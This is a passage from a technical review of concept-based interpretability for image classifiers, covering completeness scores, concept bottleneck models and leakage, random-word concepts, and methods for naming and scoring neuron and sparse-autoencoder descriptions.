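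Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) give a version of this example with many independent concepts in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Someone who knows all the concepts can predict the output perfectly, but can only guess if one is missing. They also point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still explain very little of a network's predictions, because the method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. An engineer who tested "upright outline" on the toy pedestrian detector would find that it matters, but might never suspect that the texture matters too.

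### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues therefore proposed a score for a whole set of concepts:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

Suppose a network classifies 76 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the best rule that uses only the concept values classifies 61 per cent correctly. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be correct 0.1 per cent of the time. The completeness score is then (61 − 0.1)/(76 − 0.1), or about 0.80.

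To test how accurately the network can predict from the concepts alone, the researchers measure how far the activity in each part of the image extends along each concept's direction, and set low values to zero. A small added network learns to reconstruct the chosen layer's activity from these values, and the rest of the original network uses the reconstruction to make its prediction.

The formula compares predictions with the true labels, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the concepts reproduce 80 per cent of the network's outputs. A rule that is also right 76 per cent of the time gets a perfect score, even if it is right about different images. In the worst case, it would agree with the network on only 52 per cent of all images. Reproducing the network's mistakes does not raise the score either, so a set of concepts could be "complete" and still be useless to an engineer who wants to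 know why a detector misses certain people.

Yeh and colleagues used the completeness score to search for concepts as well as to test them. They took a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90 per cent accuracy and looked for 70 directions that together maximised the score. Removing near-duplicates left 53. One responded to grass and mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and another responded to oval heads with large round eyes. The search needed an extra term that rewarded directions whose closest image patches resembled one another, because a high score does not by itself make a direction recognisable.

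### Concepts found by factorisation

Another way to find concepts is to break a layer's activity into parts that recur across many images. Kůr and colleagues describe a method called ICE, which uses non-negative matrix factorisation to do this. In ResNet-50, the last group of layers before the output produces a list of 2,048 non-negative numbers for each of 49 positions in an image. ICE collects these lists from many photographs of one class, such as buses, and finds a small set of directions that can be multiplied and added together to approximate every list. Neither the directions nor the multipliers can be negative, so the parts never cancel out. People then look at the image regions where each part is strongest and try to name it.

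ICE then explains the "bus" score as a sum. If "wheel" has an average strength of 0.6 and a weight of 5, it contributes 3.0. If "window" has a strength of 0.4 and a weight of 2, it contributes 0.8. With a constant of 0.5, the total is 4.3. If the network's actual score was 4.9, the sum leaves 0.6 unexplained.

Kůr and colleagues put limits on this shortfall. They treat any such method as a pair of functions: an encoder E, which turns a layer's activity into concept strengths, and a decoder D, which turns the strengths back into activity. They then define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over images:

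- Reconstruction error is the difference between the layer's activity and the rebuilt version.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the network's output and the output it gives when the rebuilt activity replaces the original.
- Completeness error is the difference between the network's output and the best prediction that any rule could make from the concept strengths.

Their main result is

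completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because decoding the strengths and running the rest of the network is one rule for predicting the output, so the best possible rule must do at least as well. The second holds because L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference in activity. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. Unlike the completeness score, these bounds concern the network's actual outputs, including its mistakes.

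Five kinds of encoder and decoder were fitted to a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts, to test how close the bounds are to the real errors. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper limit, mainly because most of the directions in which the reconstruction was wrong don't affect the final layer's output. The best new rules found reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9 per cent. So in practice, fidelity error is a good estimate of completeness error, and it is much easier to measure.

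### Complete but nameless

None of these errors depends on whether anyone can name the concepts. For example, if we declare each of the 2,048 numbers in the layer to be a "concept", the encoder and decoder have nothing to do, and all three errors are zero. The explanation is then complete, but we have learned nothing about the network. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

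Real methods come close to this case. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, fitted a sparse autoencoder to a ResNet-50. Activity rebuilt from an average of 39 directions per image, none of them yet named, preserved about 97 per cent of the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

Testing whether people can name a direction requires people, or a model standing in for them. Yeh and colleagues ran such a test on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the correct labels. Participants looked at the ten image patches closest to each discovered direction and chose the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the researchers' own method, and an average of 3.75 with k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar patches. But every relevant concept in this test was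 a simple shape and participants had a list of all 15, whereas a direction found in real photographs may not match anything on any list.

### Forcing a network to predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the naming problem by starting with a fixed list of named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, the first part of the model estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the second part predicts the label from those values alone. The training images need concept labels as well as class labels. In other versions, the second part receives the concepts' raw scores, before the model converts them to values between 0 and 1.

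A person can check the concept values against the image and change one that looks wrong. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a model that classifies skin lesions wrongly diagnosed a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so later versions get their lists from language models. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, asked GPT-3 which visual features would help distinguish each class in a photograph, then used CLIP to score every image against every answer. LaBo, an earlier system, uses 50 such phrases per class by default, or 10,000 for the 200 species in CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. Language models suggest some phrases that describe nothing visible. Srivastava,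 Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" on one list, and De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" on a list for skin lesions.

If the list leaves out something the task needs, the model loses accuracy. Some designs recover it with a residual channel, a second route from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes such a model as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the list of estimated concept values and ψ(x) is an unrestricted summary of the image. Removing the second route can reduce accuracy substantially, and the size of the loss roughly measures what the names don't cover. But a user who sees only the concept values can't tell how much of a given prediction came from ψ(x).

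### Leakage

Even without a second route, a concept's value can carry information through the bottleneck that the concept's name doesn't describe. Suppose a model has one concept, "upright", and must separate 50 pedestrians from 50 lamp posts. All 100 are upright, so a rule based on the concept's true value, which is always 1, can be right only half the time. But if the model gives "upright" a value of 0.97 for pedestrians and 0.91 for lamp posts, the second part of the model can classify everything correctly with a cut-off at 0.94. A check of the concept labels would show no errors, because all 100 values are on the correct side of 0.5. The model's explanation would be that the figure is upright, while the real reason might be a fine texture that slightly raises the value.

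*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy anyone could get from the true concept values, or zero if the difference is negative. In this example it is 100 − 50, or 50 percentage points. Leakage also undermines people's ability to correct the concept values, which is the main benefit of a bottleneck. If someone corrects a lamp post's "upright" value from 0.91 to the true value of 1, the model will classify the lamp post as a pedestrian.

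Another measure uses information theory. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines concept-task leakage as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true value of the concept, ĉ is the model's estimate and y is the class label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when two labels are equally likely. I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. The true value of "upright" tells us nothing about the label, while the model's estimate settles it, so the leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, compares how much two estimated concepts reveal about each other with how much their true values do.

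The most direct remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part of the model. In the example, all 100 values become 1 and the accuracy falls back to 50 per cent. Rounding can't help if the errors still distinguish the classes after rounding. A model that gave "upright" a value of 0.6 for pedestrians and 0.4 for lamp posts would still separate them, although a check against the concept labels would now show that lamp posts were wrongly marked as not upright.

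Other designs make leakage easier. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single one, which improves accuracy but, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), tends to increase leakage because the list has room for more than the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four designs, with one training run for each:

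| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The model in the last row has low leakage, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry any extra information. Low leakage is a good result only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

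### Random words as concepts

If the names on the list matter, replacing them with nonsense should make the model much less accurate. Yan and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs by replacing each attribute with one to five random English words and using CLIP to score the images against these phrases. With 512 phrases, the model was as accurate with random words as with attributes from GPT-3. The accuracy with random words fell only a little when the number of phrases was reduced to 256, but dropped sharply at 64.

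The number 512 is no coincidence, since it is also the length of the list that this version of CLIP produces for each image. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the network's activity consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best classifier for "sparrow" is 3z₁ + z₂. Let one nonsense concept, "pizza", have the value z₁ + z₂, and another, "violin", the value z₁ − z₂. Then

2 × pizza + violin = 3z₁ + z₂,

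which is exactly the classifier we wanted. The bottleneck has rearranged the network's activity without restricting it.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general result for concepts that are random weighted sums of a network's activity. With k concepts and d dimensions of activity, the average squared error in reproducing any linear classifier is at most λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖², where w is the classifier's list of weights and λ is the variance of the activity in the direction where it varies most. This bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when k = d. A bottleneck with thousands of concepts can therefore match the original network whatever its concepts are called, so its accuracy is not evidence that the names explain anything.

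Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that were meaningful but repetitive, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". These did worse than random words when the list was long, because their vectors point in similar directions and lose information, but better when it was short. The meaning of the words begins to matter when the list is too short to retain all the information in the network's output.

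A similar result for CLIP on its own has a different explanation. Researchers had improved CLIP's accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3 to the class names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the scores over several descriptions. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words or strings such as "jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy across eight image datasets was 57.34 per cent with class names alone, 58.56 per cent with the GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57 per cent with the random text.

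Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of a prompt. The gain is not leakage through a bottleneck, since every prompt still contained the class name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) argues that the meaning of well-chosen descriptions does help. It selects descriptions using feedback from the image-text model and finds an improvement that averaging doesn't explain. The two results are compatible because Roth and colleagues tested descriptions that hadn't been selected for usefulness.

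### Limiting the number of concepts

Random concepts work because there are so many of them, so Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models that use the same small number of concepts. Their measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. They recommend a limit of five, which a person can easily inspect.

Without a limit on the number of concepts a model uses, showing users only the most important ones can mislead them. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 81 per cent of LaBo's predictions on the bird photographs changed. For their own model, VLG-CBM, which already had an average of five concepts per class, 0.12 per cent changed. In the human studies reported in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), people could handle at most 32 concepts, while some existing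 methods used several hundred.

With five effective concepts per class, meaning makes a clear difference in some cases but not in others. Srivastava and colleagues compared an untrained layer of random concepts with two models whose concepts came from a language model:

| Network and images | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
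| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ResNet-18, birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

In the last row, random concepts scored 15 points higher than the label-free model. The ResNet-18 had probably already learned to separate the bird species, so almost any direction in its activity carried information about them.

A stricter completeness score would use the accuracy of random concepts in place of chance. De Santis and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 is 76.15 per cent accurate on ImageNet. By the original formula, the label-free model in the second row has a completeness of (60.30 − 0.1)/(76.15 − 0.1), or 0.79. By the stricter one, it has (60.30 − 41.49)/(76.15 − 41.49), or 0.54. On the birds, the stricter score would be negative. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar quantity, the gain in accuracy over random concepts.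 On CIFAR-10, an ordinary bottleneck with about 57 random concepts per class scored 89.20 per cent. Two bottlenecks with the same number of meaningful concepts scored 90.93 and 91.15 per cent, a gain of about two points. The paper's own design, which arranges small bottlenecks in a hierarchy, used only seven concepts per class. It scored 91.59 per cent with meaningful concepts and 76.46 with random ones.

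### Leakage through the training labels

VLG-CBM has the best figures in the comparison above, but De Santis and colleagues showed that its figures on the bird photographs depend on another kind of leakage. To improve the concept labels, VLG-CBM uses a language model to list concepts for each class. An object detector that accepts written descriptions then searches the images for those concepts, which filters out any that aren't visible. To save time, VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of the class it was listed for. If "hooked beak" is listed for only one species of gull, the detector never marks a hooked beak on any other bird. The concept layer therefore learns something very close to "is this species of gull".

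When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM still nearly matched the original network's accuracy, using only one or two concepts per prediction. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent a model from predicting accurately with such phrases, because a single concept that stands for a class is enough.

When the detector checked every concept on every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts. The revised model still identified 69.12 per cent of the birds correctly, but it could hardly detect its own concepts. Given one image with a concept and one without, it assigned the higher value to the right image only 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the worst tenth of its concepts, the figure was 46 per cent. Errors in the detector's labels may explain part of this, but the values probably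 also carried information other than the concepts, because the model identified so many birds despite detecting the concepts so poorly.

### How large is the gap now?

De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from the network itself. They fit a sparse autoencoder to an existing network. For each of the autoencoder's directions, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and GPT-4.1 suggests a name. They treat the name as a hypothesis. GPT-4.1 then labels each of about 1,000 images, sampled across classes, for whether the named concept is present, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. The final predictions therefore depend on concept values trained to match the names, not directly on the autoencoder's directions.

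They also changed the way of counting concepts. A class such as "pineapple" may need different concepts for a peeled fruit and a plant in a field, although any one photograph needs only a few. They therefore count how many concepts it takes to make up 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class score, averaged over images and classes. At five concepts by this count, the accuracies were:

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
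|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| Concepts from the network itself | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 69.12% | 64.55% | too costly to run |
| Label-free model | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |

With the best method, restricting the network to a few named concepts per prediction lowers its accuracy by 3 to 7 points. On ImageNet, the completeness score is about 0.95 if we let the new final step replace the original network's. Allowing more concepts reduces the loss slightly, to an average of 2.5 points on ImageNet across limits of 5 to 30 concepts.

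It is less clear how much of this is due to the names. On the bird photographs, the concepts from the network did better than random words when the limit was three to five concepts, but random words did about as well when it was ten or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even with few concepts, models with random words are far more accurate than chance, so the limit reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

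The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1's labels for the birds matched existing human labels 69 per cent of the time when it was given 25 images at once, and 74 per cent when it was given them one by one. Labelling one by one would have raised the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. A single non-expert supplied each one, often for distinctions as fine as "red belly" and "rufous belly". Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1, but no model can resolve disagreements about colours that have no clear boundary between them, such as red and rufous.

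Possible errors in human labels also make leakage hard to estimate. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a classifier recognised 47.38 per cent of the birds when it used human labels for 312 human-designed attributes, and 52.60 per cent when it used CLIP's scores for the same attributes. The extra five points could be leakage, because CLIP's scores may carry information that the attributes' names do not. Yan and colleagues think the gap arose because the human labels contain many mistakes. We can't separate these explanations without reliable labels.

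### From pixels to concept values

A bottleneck makes only the last step of a prediction readable. In De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet model, both "modem" and "radio" depend on antennas and on ports or switches, while indicator lights point to a modem and control knobs to a radio. A reader can follow that step, but the model estimates "control knobs" from the activity of an ordinary ResNet-50. De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to check whether the model learned the concept as intended or from something that tends to appear with it.

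A concept can be harder for a network to learn than the class it is supposed to explain. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* compared the two for indoor and outdoor scenes, such as kitchens, and found at least one such concept in the explanation of every scene.

The invisible patterns from the relabelling experiments could therefore affect a bottleneck model too. A perturbation that makes a standard network classify a lamp post as a pedestrian might do the same to a bottleneck model by raising its values for "has legs" and "upright". The list of concepts would then correctly explain how the model got from those values to "pedestrian", but not why the lamp post got a high value for "has legs".

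## Can free-form language describe what a network's units respond to?

Explaining why a lamp post gets a high value for "has legs" requires describing the parts of the network that produce that value. Researchers usually describe one unit at a time. A unit is anything inside the network that gives a single number for each image, such as one number in a layer's activity or the strength of one direction in a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few directions from a large set). Researchers look for a phrase that lets a person predict which images will make that number high.

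### From a list of labels to any sentence

David Bau and colleagues began this line of work in 2017 with Network Dissection. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which about 1,200 concepts are marked pixel by pixel. The method finds the regions of each image where a unit is most active and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. It scores each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. If a unit is active on 300 pixels, dogs cover 400 and the two regions share 200, the IoU is 200/500, or 0.4. The method names the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, so it can't use a name that Broden lacks.

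Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single label describes them well. In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the search to logical combinations such as "cat OR dog". A later version splits a unit's activity into five ranges and finds a combination for each, because the original search explained only the strongest responses. Linear Explanations (2024) adds weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which can show that a unit responds more to dogs than to cats.

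MILAN (2022) describes units without a fixed list of concepts. It trains a small captioning network on human descriptions of the images that most strongly activate units, and this network then generates a phrase for any new unit. CLIP-Dissect (2023) returns to a list, made up of thousands of common English words, but doesn't need labelled images. It uses CLIP to score each image against every word, then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activity. Describe-and-Dissect captions the parts of images that activate a unit most and uses a language model to summarise the captions.

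MAIA (2024) gives a language model that can process images a set of tools for running experiments. The model can look at a unit's top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. If all the top images showed dogs on grass, for example, it could replace the grass with sand and check whether the unit still responded. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). Describing 100 units cost $65 in one network and $116 in another. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 of the units in the first network and 20 in the second.

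### How LINE describes a unit

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use a simpler loop of the same kind. Their method needs to read a unit's activity on any image, but it doesn't need the network's weights. For each unit, it works as follows:

1. Run 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network and record the unit's average activity for each class.
2. Start a scoreboard with the names of the five highest-scoring classes and five random ones.
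3. Give the scoreboard to a language model, which proposes a new description. If "strawberry" and "cherry" both score highly, it might propose "red fruit".
4. Have an image generator make five realistic pictures that fit the description, from varied angles and in varied lighting.
5. Run the pictures through the network. The unit's average activity on them is the description's score, which goes on the scoreboard.
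6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times, then have the language model combine the top three descriptions into a summary and score that too. The description with the highest score wins.

The ten starting names also get scores from generated pictures, so that all the scores are comparable. For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The loop then found "weightlifting", whose pictures activated the unit more strongly. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, although Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the unit's broader meaning. A weakness of scoring by average activity is that a narrow description of the images that activate a unit most will score higher than a broader one that covers more of what the unit responds to.

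After ten rounds, the language model's free-form description beat all 1,000 ImageNet class names for 25 per cent of units on average, and a class name won for the rest. When the researchers allowed 20 rounds, better descriptions kept appearing until about the fifteenth.

### Ways to score a description

In simulation, a person or model uses only a unit's description to predict its activity on a set of images. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For vision networks, an image-text model can make the predictions, using its rating of how well the description matches each image as the predicted activity.

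Another approach is to generate images that fit the description and test whether the unit responds to them more than to unrelated control images. CoSy, a 2024 benchmark, measures this in two ways. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image, so 0.5 is chance level. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on the generated images minus its average on the control images.

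Researchers can also ask people. Most human studies have shown raters the images that activate a unit most strongly and asked whether the description fits them, which can make a poor description look perfect. Suppose we run 10,000 photographs through a network and record one unit's activity:

| Photographs | Number | Activity for each | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with the strongest response | 20 | 10 | 200 |
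| Other dogs | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| Rugs, hay and long grass | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 20 images that activate the unit most all show dogs, so raters would give the description "dog" full marks. But dogs account for only 18 per cent of the unit's total activity (680 of 3,680). Across all 10,000 photographs, the correlation between the unit's activity and the presence of a dog is 0.27. For "dog or shaggy surface" it would be 0.87. Later layers receive the unit's weak responses as well as its strong ones, so an engineer who knew it only as the dog unit would not expect a pile of hay to affect the output.

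### Sanity checks for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put existing ways of scoring descriptions into a single mathematical framework and tested the scores themselves. They begin with six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for the dogs and the cat:

| Description | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
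|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Raters who see only top images measure the first column, which can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal". The second column can't distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog" and "cat", and only the IoU identifies "pet" as the right description.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. Each starts with the set of images that fit a unit's correct description. The missing labels test removes half of them at random, as if the description had become too narrow. The extra labels test adds random images until the set doubles, as if the description had become too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models, and on idealised units, and passed a score only if it fell for more than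 90 per cent of units in every case.

Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The last two are standard measures for rare categories. The score based on top images never fell in the extra labels test. A popular compromise, which computes the correlation on a mixture of top images and random ones, fell for only 60 per cent of the real units in that test. Most failures involved rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a flamingo, doubling the flamingo labels adds one mistake per 1,000 images, and a score that depends mostly on the other 998 hardly changes.

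Scores from generated images tend to favour narrow descriptions. If a unit responds to all pets and its description is "dog", every generated picture will show a dog and activate the unit, so the test will not reveal that the unit also responds to cats.

### How large are the gains?

LINE's best results are on the CoSy benchmark. Across six trained networks, its average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the benchmark's scores passes both sanity checks. LINE's search and the benchmark also used pictures from the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator, its benchmark scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

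They therefore added a simulation test on ordinary photographs, with predictions from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. The average correlation was 0.047 for LINE, 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. But a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six networks. On the other four, its average was 0.058 and LINE's was 0.056. LINE's large lead over Describe-and-Dissect on generated pictures disappears when the test covers everything the unit responds to, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect remains.

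The absolute size of these correlations means little, because it depends on how researchers convert an image-text model's scores into predictions. For CLIP-Dissect on the same layer of ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues got 0.033, while the crowdsourcing team got 0.19 with a different conversion.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, put more effort into rejecting bad descriptions. They first compare each unit's strongest responses with its typical one and set aside units with no clear preference. For each remaining unit, they take 20 top-activating images, crop them to the active region and group similar crops, so that a unit with two functions can get two descriptions. CLIP then finds the best matches for each group in a fixed list of phrases. An image generator makes pictures of each matched phrase, and the researchers count how many activate the unit more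 strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do. For one unit with two candidate phrases, 26 per cent of the pictures of "small round beards" passed this test, compared with 98 per cent for "curly dense coat".

On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' descriptions had an average activation rate of 86 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect's. Some of this gain comes from discarding every description with a below-average rate before averaging the rest. Without that step the rate was 73 per cent. Rejecting bad descriptions is still useful, since an engineer is better off with no description of a unit than with a wrong one. But a high average among the remaining descriptions doesn't show that words can describe most of the network.

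### Asking people about more than the top images

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted human ratings that would reflect a unit's activity on all images. Labelling a whole collection for a single description would cost about $600, so they showed raters only 90 images per unit. They used SigLIP to choose images likely to have a large effect on the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection. This reduced the cost of their comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

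Mistakes by raters were a bigger problem than one might expect. In a trial, raters were wrong 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in one image in 100 and two raters independently report seeing it, the probability that it is really there is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31.

The researchers therefore used this formula to combine the ratings, instead of taking a majority vote. They compared five methods on 100 random units in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with one concept per description. The average correlations between people's labels and the units' activity were:

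| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT (ImageNet class names) | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

These figures assume that every concept is equally rare. When SigLIP's estimates replaced that assumption, the correlations for Linear Explanations rose to 0.21 and 0.24. This version may favour Linear Explanations, which also used SigLIP to choose its concepts.

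Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction can explain, so even the best of these descriptions explain only about 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in a typical unit's activity. The true share is probably higher, because raters' mistakes lower the correlation and a yes-or-no label can't capture how strongly a unit responds. Longer descriptions also explain more. In an automated test with SigLIP, weighted combinations averaging about two concepts reached a correlation of 0.35 on the vision transformer, which is still only 12 per cent of the variation.

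MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect can write far more detailed descriptions than the methods that choose from a list, yet they did no better overall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit. Newer language models would probably write more consistent descriptions than the 2024 models in the study, but a model shown only the 20 dogs will still miss the hay.

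### Would other images lead to a different description?

A unit's description also depends on the images that researchers happen to use. In December 2025, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much. They drew 100 new collections from the original images, each the same size as the original but with some images repeated and others missing, and repeated the search for a description on each one. The table shows how often, on average, a unit's most common description came up:

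| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% |
| Vision transformer | 51% | 91% |
| ConvNeXt | 54% | 28% |

Some of the changes may be harmless, as when one near-synonym replaces another. But a stable description can still be a poor one. Network Dissection was most stable on the vision transformer, but in the automated comparison that accompanied the crowdsourced study, its descriptions of units in a network of that design had a correlation of only 0.03 with the units' activity. That comparison may be unfair to Network Dissection, because the method requires a map of where a unit is active and these units produced only one number per image.

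Yan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a search can go wrong by chance. Suppose it picks the best of |C| concepts using n random images. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen concept's true score is within 2r of the best score on the list. If the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, then

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n ).

With 3,000 concepts, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, 2r is only about 0.02. But if a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and the unit is active just as rarely, a completely wrong description can still be 99.8 per cent accurate. IoU is more informative, but only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present count towards n. With 500 such images, 2r rises to about 0.22.

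Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness. It means that the search has found nearly the best concept on the list, but the best one may still be a poor description. They also show how to build a short list of candidates that will probably include the right concept, again assuming that it was among the options and clearly better than the others.

### Describing sparse-autoencoder directions

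Single units may be hard to describe because each mixes several features. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested how well words describe the directions that autoencoders find in vision networks. They trained three types of autoencoder on the activity of three networks, using three image collections.

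They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each. For a given direction, a language model read the captions from five top images, along with the direction's strength in each square, and proposed a description. Using that description and the captions, it then predicted the strengths for five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, averaged over about 200 directions for each autoencoder:

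| Type of autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variation not reconstructed | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 50% | 1–7% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps the strongest) | about 20% | 1–10% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (adds directions one by one) | about 1% | 1–11% | 0.28–0.43 |

The autoencoders therefore leave 1 to 11 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity unreconstructed. This remainder is small on average but could still matter, because a faint pattern that affects the output may add little to the variation. The descriptions lose more information. The TopK autoencoders rebuilt at least 90 per cent of the variation, yet descriptions of their directions predicted almost nothing in some cases.

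These scores also come from a mixture of top and random images, the compromise that failed the extra labels test, so they may be too high for overly broad descriptions. On the other hand, the captions lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that the resulting descriptions used mostly generic words. They acknowledge that a low score might reflect a poor caption or a weak language model rather than a direction that is hard to describe. In a small survey on two directions, "branches" and "water", people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's, but with only 14 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

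These results don't give a reliable estimate of what share of directions lack an adequate description. The published figures are averages, and researchers haven't agreed on how well a description must predict a unit's activity to count as adequate. An average score of 0.3 could mean that every direction has a mediocre description, or that a third have excellent ones and the rest have none.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes autoencoder directions without using captions or top images. The researchers feed a blank white image to a vision network connected to a language model, artificially activate one direction, and have the language model describe the image. Since the image is blank, anything in the description must come from the direction or from the language model's own tendencies. This shows what the direction contributes to the language model's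 output, but not which photographs activate the direction.

### A comparison with monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have the same problem with real neurons. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, May 2026) describes 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 from V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes. The researchers couldn't show a monkey a million pictures, so they used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response to any image.

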